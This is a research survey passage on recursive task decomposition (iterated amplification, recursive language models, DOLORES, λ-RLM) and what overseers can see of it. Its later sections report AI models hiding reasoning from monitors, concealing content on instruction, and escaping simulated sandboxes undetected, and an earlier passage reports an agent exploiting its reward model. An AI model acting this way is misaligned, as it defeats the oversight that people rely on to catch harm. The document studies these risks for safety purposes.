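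An agent can also learn to exploit errors in its reward model. In one experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, an agent learned an Atari game from a reward model that no longer received human feedback. Its score according to the model rose while its real score in the game collapsed. Giving feedback during training lets people correct such errors, but they have to notice them first. Leike and colleagues considered it an important open question whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next.

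Hubinger compares the three signals by what they ask of people and what they make possible:

| Signal | The person's output | Main attraction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | An answer | Its ideal limit consists only of people | It can't use ideas that nobody in the tree would have |
| Approval | A score for an answer | X can propose ideas that people only have to recognise | X learns to sound convincing |
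| Recursive reward modelling | Feedback on an outcome | Agents can learn long-term strategies | Agents may compete for influence over the final result |

Judging seems likely to give more training signal per hour than answering, but Hubinger is not sure. A powerful language model that measures the distance between two answers could also make imitation informative.

### Summarising books

An early experiment put real people into such a scheme. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Their general pseudocode closely matches the step function H. In types, it comes to:

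```
decompose_if_needed : Task × List(Task × Response) → Decompose(Task) | Respond
answer_directly     : Task × List(Task × Response) → Response
```

The first function produces one subtask at a time, so later subtasks can depend on earlier answers. For books, a fixed program replaces it. The program cuts the text into pieces of similar length and requests a summary of each. An average book has about 200 pieces of around 600 tokens. The program joins their summaries into about 20 longer texts and requests summaries of those. Two more rounds of this usually leave a single summary. Each task also includes earlier summaries from the same level, to give the model context on what has happened so far. The model and the human labellers perform only the second function.

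The labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and a reward model learned their preferences. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which above the lowest level was a set of other summaries, so they didn't have to read the book. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long in total as a single task in the tree. The time spent on about 100,000 labels would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 whole books.

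The experiment also compared imitation with evaluation, using a smaller model and passages from the beginning of books. After 10,000 written summaries, 10,000 comparisons improved the model much more than another 10,000 written summaries did. Comparisons were about three times faster to collect. With half as much data, the two methods did about equally well, so evaluation worked better only once the model was already decent.

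Wu and colleagues tested the models on 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data had been collected. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best large model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these ratings too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

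### Trouble at the top of the tree

Training at the higher levels of the tree brought no improvement. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 pieces of each book and the summary that combines them did as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree. The last large model trained on full trees was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain this and did not rule out a bug or chance.

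The paper identifies several difficulties. The higher tasks use summaries from the levels below as input, and when those are confusing, labellers agree less often about which combined summary is better. The training signal is therefore weakest on the higher tasks, where no other signal is easily available. The full-tree runs also gave the lowest level only about a third of the training tasks, although it makes up about nine tenths of the work on a real book. Finally, every update to the model changes the summaries that the next level receives, so the model always receives inputs it hasn't trained on. This is another form of the closure requirement. Covering the right kinds of task was easy, since every task was a summary, but their contents kept changing.

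The ratings for whole books were lower than those for any single level. This is some evidence that errors accumulate, which Leike and colleagues had left as an open question. Labellers might have caught more mistakes if they could have looked up the original text, but GPT-3's limited context made this hard.

Some errors came from the decomposition itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for somebody's hand for a dance, but a model that saw only that passage summarised it as a marriage proposal. A summary can also miss resentment that grows over a whole book, because each sign of it is too minor to appear in the summary of its chapter. Ought's judges had faced the same two problems with film reviews. Better labels would not solve either problem, because the labeller sees the same fragment as the model.

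Wu and colleagues also kept the decomposition tree instead of training a model to summarize a book in one step. A one-step model would have required a much longer context and saved little computation, because most of the computation happens at the lowest level of the tree. Keeping the tree let people trace a suspicious claim in a summary back to the original text. But the project therefore tested recursive supervision by people without a person's own decompositions or the final distillation of the 2018 design.

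### Related training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has trained models on decompositions from other models. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes systems in which a language model handles a long text by writing code that calls further models on parts of it. The researchers recorded how a large Qwen model split and combined such tasks, filtered the records, and trained a much smaller Qwen model to imitate them. Each training example was one turn by the top-level model. Training ran for 300 steps of 64 examples each, or at most 19,200 examples. It took 48 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips and led to substantial gains.

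This is the second process of the 2018 loop, with a larger model in place of H. Like H′, the small model learns when to delegate and what to ask, and it learns from about as many examples as there were calls to H in 2018. The researchers guessed that training the top of the tree would be enough. But the model still calls its helpers every time it answers a question, so the decomposition remains part of the finished system. Human judgement enters only through what the large model has already learned.

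*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to distillation. A trained "decomposer" adds subquestions to each training problem as hints. A second model, the reasoner, learns by reinforcement learning from problems whose answers a program can check. When the reasoner fails to solve a problem, an additional loss uses the hints to guide it. As in iterated amplification, subquestions help a model learn a harder task. But this method relies on checkable answers to determine what is correct, and iterated amplification was meant for tasks without them.

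Other projects work on evaluating answers rather than copying a person's decompositions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to produce reward labels and reports that it helps a weak judge reward a stronger model's answers. The paper compares debate with showing the judge only the answer and with letting the judge hear a single adviser. It cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) has people judge critiques of an answer, or critiques of those critiques. They may reject both sides, which a judge can't do in a debate that must have a winner and a loser.

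A more direct way to use the steps of a decomposition is a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of methods for making AI agents reliable, reports that the evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where steps often have checkable answers. Open-ended work rarely provides such labels, and the review says it is too early to rank process reward models, debate and recursive reward modelling for agents in practical use. The transcripts that H produces in the first process of the 2018 loop could supply some of the missing labels, since they record which steps a person took and what they concluded from each answer. The transcripts would be only as good as the person's decompositions, and they would take someone time to make.

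## Language models in the decomposer's role

People play H slowly and inconsistently, so many researchers have given the role to a language model, which reads the workspace as a prompt and writes the next action. This suits the formal model because a language model's output depends only on the prompt, the model's parameters and chance. A person remembers a workspace they have seen, but researchers can give a language model the same workspace a hundred times and estimate the distribution Δ(Action) by counting how often it chooses each action. They can also change one subanswer and rerun the step to see whether the reply changes. Rewording the instructions changes every copy of H at once, with no workers to retrain.

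Code can enforce the types too. If H must return Ask or Reply, a program can reject anything else and call the model again, as one did with badly formatted moves in the million-step Towers of Hanoi run. But a program can only check the form of an action, so a well-formed list of useless subquestions would pass.

### A recipe with a depth limit

Ought calls a program that describes how to break down a task a *recipe*. Ought's *Primer*, a tutorial on writing such programs for language models, builds up to recursive question answering in four chapters. They cover asking subquestions, answering them, using the answers, and letting subquestions have subquestions. The following sketch has the same four parts, though the code is not the tutorial's own:

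```
def subquestions(q: str) -> list[str]:
    reply = model("List up to four questions that would help answer: " + q)
    return parse_list(reply)[:4]      # fails if the reply is not a list

def answer(q: str, depth: int) -> str:
    notes: list[tuple[str, str]] = []
    if depth > 0:
        for s in subquestions(q):
            notes.append((s, answer(s, depth - 1)))
    return model(f"Notes: {notes}. Question: {q}. Answer:")
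```

The depth falls by one at each level, so the recursion ends regardless of what the model writes. With four subquestions per question, a depth of 1 takes 6 calls to the model, a depth of 2 takes 26 and a depth of 4 takes 426. The recipe uses the fixed-plan signature, since the model lists all its subquestions before it reads any answers. It also splits every question above the bottom level, even "What is 3 × 5019?". At the bottom level, the model has to answer because the return type has no value for "inconclusive". A developer can fix each of these limitations with a few lines of code.

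### People who repair the decomposition

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), from Ought, turned this kind of editing into a method. A developer starts with a simple recipe and runs it on questions with known answers. When an answer is wrong, the developer looks through a record of every call to find the step that failed, then splits that step further or rewrites its prompt. Ought built a viewer called ICE to show the tree of calls and each call's inputs and outputs.

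One task was to describe the placebo in a clinical trial from the paper that reported it. In a first recipe, the model might pick the most relevant section of the paper and then describe the placebo from it. If the answer is wrong, the record shows whether the model picked the wrong section or misread the right one. The developer might then have the model list every experiment in the paper and check whether each one used a placebo.

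On held-out test questions, accuracy rose from 25% with a simpler recipe to 65% on the placebo task, from 53% to 70% on whether trial participants stuck to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language processing papers. Reppert and colleagues explain that their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts. The decompositions in the BREAK data had also helped mainly by finding the right passages.

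The person in this method no longer works inside the tree. They write H as a program and revise it between runs, so their judgement goes into the program rather than into any particular answer. They also always had the correct answers to compare with. Without them, a developer would have to recognise a bad step by reading it.

Reppert and colleagues also cite Press and others (2022), who measured how well models combine the answers to subquestions. When a model answered every subquestion correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. This gap narrowed when the model wrote out its reasoning, and narrowed further when it asked and answered follow-up questions.

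### Separate contexts and faithful reasoning

A record of subquestions is useful to an overseer only if the answer depends on them. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Models often write unfaithful reasoning. For example, they can choose the answer a user hinted at without mentioning the hint in their reasoning.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether decomposition makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful. To decide whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch, for example, the model generates subquestions about what kind of animal he is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is. In *factored decomposition*, a fresh copy of the model answers each subquestion without being given the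 original question. The first copy uses the answers to drop, edit or add to its remaining subquestions, and the process repeats until it outputs a marker that it has finished. A last call to the model takes all the subquestions and answers and picks the final answer. So H is a step function here, except that it can send out several questions at a time.

They compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (*chain of thought*) and with a version in which the model asks and answers its subquestions in one continuous text. The test used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections:

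| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to mistakes inserted in the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Higher sensitivity means that the final answer depended more on the written steps. The question-and-answer format accounts for most of the improvement in the third row, because in both versions with subquestions the model changed its answer much more often when the steps contained a mistake. The format alone did not protect against bias. When the model answered the subquestions in one context, a misleading hint did more damage than it did to chain of thought. The hint did much less damage when separate copies of the model answered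 the subquestions, presumably because those copies never saw it.

Factored decomposition, which answers subquestions in separate contexts, is about four percentage points less accurate than chain of thought. On a set of elementary science questions, it scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% the model reached by answering directly after seeing a few examples.

The subquestions can still be biased, because the copy of the model that writes them receives the whole prompt, including any hint, and can write questions that favour the suggested answer. The last call can also ignore subanswers that don't fit that answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expect these effects to be smaller than bias in the reasoning itself.

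### Three systems that decompose at run time

In later systems the model has more freedom, or a formal structure replaces some of it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab of MIT first posted *Recursive Language Models* in December 2025. In 2026, a team at the University of Washington published *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), which describes an agent called DOLORES. The system with guaranteed termination by Roy and colleagues, λ-RLM, is a typed alternative to the MIT system. All three take text and return text, so from outside each looks like a single language model. They differ in who chooses the split and what ends the recursion:

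| System | Who splits the task | When the recursion ends |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive language model | The model, in code it writes as it goes | When the code sets a variable called Final, or at a limit on depth |
| DOLORES | The model, following examples written by people | When the model writes a program with no further call to DOLORES |
| λ-RLM | A fixed planner, after the model names the type of task | When every piece of text is shorter than a set length |

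**Recursive language models.** The user's text goes into a variable in a Python session, and the model at the top sees only its length, its first few words and how to access it. The model writes code that reads parts of the text, searches it or calls further models on pieces of it. The program runs the code and returns only a short excerpt of whatever the code prints. In the notation used so far:

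```
Workspace = Summary(text) × List(Code × Summary(printed output))
Action    = Code
H : Workspace → Δ(Action)
```

Variable names work like Ought's pointers, so the model can pass on a chapter, or the results of a thousand calls, without reading them. It can also build an answer longer than it could write in one go. One line of code can loop over every pair of paragraphs, whereas a person in Ought's experiments had to type each subquestion.

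Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the top-level model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls below it. One test, OOLONG-Pairs, has only 20 questions, each about pairs of entries in a 32,000-token text. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. With the text in a variable but no further calls, it scored 43.9. One level of calls raised the score to 58.0, and three levels raised it to 76.0.

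Recursion mattered less when the answer was in a few documents out of a thousand, 6 to 11 million tokens in all, where the main benefit came from keeping the text outside the model's context. The recursive system answered 91.3% of those questions correctly with one level of recursive calls and 88.0% with none. An ordinary coding agent that had the documents in a file answered 94.0% correctly.

More depth sometimes lowered accuracy. With Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, accuracy on questions about computer code fell from 66% without further calls to 44% with three levels of calls. This model often made syntax errors, and each added level gave it more chances to pass a failure upwards.

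The stopping rule does little to limit cost. The top model's context limits the number of turns, to at most 272 if each turn adds 1,000 tokens to a context of 272,000, but any turn can start any number of calls. The median run cost less than asking GPT-5 directly, but the average run cost more because some runs went on for a long time without finding an answer. Zhang and colleagues leave guardrails against runaway costs to future work.

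They also tested how much a person's advice on splitting is worth, using GPT-5.2 and a set of long reasoning problems. The figures are percentages solved:

| | All problems | Mathematics | Computer science | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 36.6 |
| Recursive system | 50.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 93.0 |
| Recursive system with hints on how to split | 65.6 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 |

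When the model chose its own decompositions, it did far worse in mathematics and computer science than it did without recursion. With the hints, it drew up a graph of the steps and solved them one by one. Evidently it could solve the parts but lacked a good way to divide the problem. Harth had made a similar point about people in an HCH tree.

**DOLORES.** The Washington team wanted to describe how people split problems in a form that a program can run. Their formal language separates *associative* steps, which rely on intuition, from *formal* ones, which follow explicit rules. Simplified, it has four functions:

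```
A : Text → Text         a language model answers directly
E : Program → Text      Python runs a program, which may call A and D
m : Text → Program      a language model writes the program
D : Text → Text         the whole system, with D(x) = E(m(x))
```

When asked for the zip code of "the City by the Bay", the system writes a short program that has A work out which city is meant and then calls D on "zip code of San Francisco". Because the program can call D again, the model never has to plan the whole solution at once and can leave a hard step as a question for a later call to divide. But nothing in the definition ensures that the questions get smaller, so the recursion might never end.

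To teach the model how to split tasks, the researchers made up two or three tasks for each benchmark and talked through how they would solve them. They turned these accounts into five to ten short examples and put them in the prompt. DOLORES beat four other systems, including the MIT system, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Its scores were on average 24.8% higher than the best competitor's, although many were low. On questions that require tracking facts through a long chain, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.369 out of 1 with DOLORES and 0.252 with the best alternative.

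DOLORES used 12.9 times as many tokens as the strongest competitor, so the researchers gave that competitor the same number of tokens by having it answer repeatedly and taking a majority vote. This changed the competitor's scores by at most 0.024, so the extra computation alone does not explain the difference in scores.

The examples do explain a lot of it, since scores fell by about 70% without them. When the researchers replaced them with written principles for splitting tasks, the model did even worse than with no guidance. They conclude that current models mostly match patterns when splitting a task and still need people to work out the decompositions. But the models they tested had between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI has released much stronger ones since GPT-5.2, so neither experiment settles how much help the best current models need.

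**λ-RLM.** Roy and colleagues leave the model almost no say in the decomposition. Their program has a small library of typed operators, most of which never call a model:

```
Split  : Text × Number → List(Text)
Map    : (α → β) × List(α) → List(β)
Filter : (α → true or false) × List(α) → List(α)
Reduce : (β × β → β) × List(β) → β
M      : Text → Text        the only call to a language model
```

The model first receives the length of the text and its first 500 characters, and picks one of six task types, such as searching or summarising. Each type has a fixed plan. For example, to count how often something occurs, the program splits the text, has the model label each piece, and adds up the labels itself. The number of model calls can be calculated before the run starts. The 128,000-token text from the earlier example needs 17 calls, one to pick the task type and one for each of its sixteen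 pieces.

Fixed plans helped small models most. λ-RLM was more accurate than the MIT system in all 12 comparisons with the smallest models, in 11 of 12 with medium ones, and in 6 of 12 with the largest. An 8-billion-parameter model using fixed plans did about as well on average (35.7%) as a 70-billion-parameter model writing its own code (36.1%). On questions about computer code, however, the largest Llama model scored 62.1% with its own code and 55.7% with the fixed plan, since writing its own code let it read files several times and go back when a search failed.

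Roy and colleagues are less convincing on how finely to split. One of their theorems gives two pieces per level as the most efficient choice, but when they discuss an experiment with random splits, they give two as an example of too few. Their results do suggest that the disadvantage of a predictable decomposition grows as models get better at choosing their own. A developer who uses the strongest models will therefore have a reason to drop the fixed plan, even though it is the one an overseer can check in advance.

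### What an overseer can see

A person can review a recipe or a fixed plan once, before any run, but if the model chooses the decomposition, somebody has to review every run. The record of each run is very detailed, though. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes recursion as a stack of *frames*, one for each open subproblem, where the model reads only the top frame. An overseer who has the whole stack knows exactly which text the model read at every step, which no experiment with people can provide.

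A helper in a separate context can use only what the asker puts in its message, so if a task is too hard to do without helpers, the important parts of the plan have to appear somewhere in the messages. A model's chain of thought, by contrast, can have nothing to do with its answer.

The protection this gives depends on how much a model can do without helpers or written steps, and that is growing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines an AI system's *monitorability* as how well monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. In the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

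*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. The best model AISI had tested before managed problems worth about 6 minutes. A single call at the bottom of a question tree can therefore contain far more reasoning that nobody sees. A model at the top could also work out its answer first and then write subquestions that lead to it. One way to test whether a model does this is to insert mistakes into subanswers, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did. Their encouraging results come from a model of the Claude 1.3 generation, so someone would have to repeat the test on current models.

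AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Decomposition could make concealment easier because each message is short. But a helper in a fresh context has no information about what to conceal unless a message includes it, and the overseer can read that message.

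In another AISI test, models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about one run in six. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions. This fits the idea that large plans are harder to hide, but AISI tested agents in a sandbox, not trees of questions, so applying the result to decomposition is a guess.

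OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that, for most practical purposes, overseers don't need a model's reasoning to be strictly faithful, as long as they can tell the particular things they care about, such as whether the model is about to cause harm. By that standard, a list of subquestions can be useful even if it leaves out most of the model's thinking. But as Christiano had pointed out, harmless steps in a decomposition can add up to something harmful, and a monitor that checks messages one at a time will miss this.

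Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, who argue that reviewers tend to go along with the explanation an agent submits with its code, which makes the review less independent. Their argument is based on how such processes work rather than on measurement. It applies directly to people reviewing the record of a decomposition, which presents the problem in the terms the model chose. These reviewers also have far too much to read. According to the same article, people at Anthropic review about thirty summaries a week from the monitoring of its coding agents, while the recipe above makes 426 calls to answer one question at a depth of 4.

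### What goes missing with the person

In iterated amplification, the reason to trust the result was that HCH consists entirely of copies of a person, H. If a language model plays H, the same construction becomes a model consulting copies of itself, and whether its decompositions are sensible depends on its training. If that training rewards only correct final answers, nothing ensures that the steps resemble human reasoning or are even easy to follow.

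In the systems described here, people still contribute hints, examples and recipes that show the model how to divide a task. These contain very little about what people want, because every benchmark had answers that a program or a researcher could check. A model playing H that had to choose between the two transit designs would pick the questions, decide how to weigh disruption now against costs later, and write a verdict. A reviewer could read every step and still not notice that none of the questions covered flooding. Ought's judges often missed such gaps in arguments about film reviews.

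A developer could restore some of the person's judgement by having a person combine the answers. In the recipe above, this means replacing the last call to the model. At a depth of 4, a person would combine answers 85 times for one question if they did it at every level, but only once if they did it just at the top. In the second case, they would decide how much each risk matters, but from four answers to questions that the model chose.
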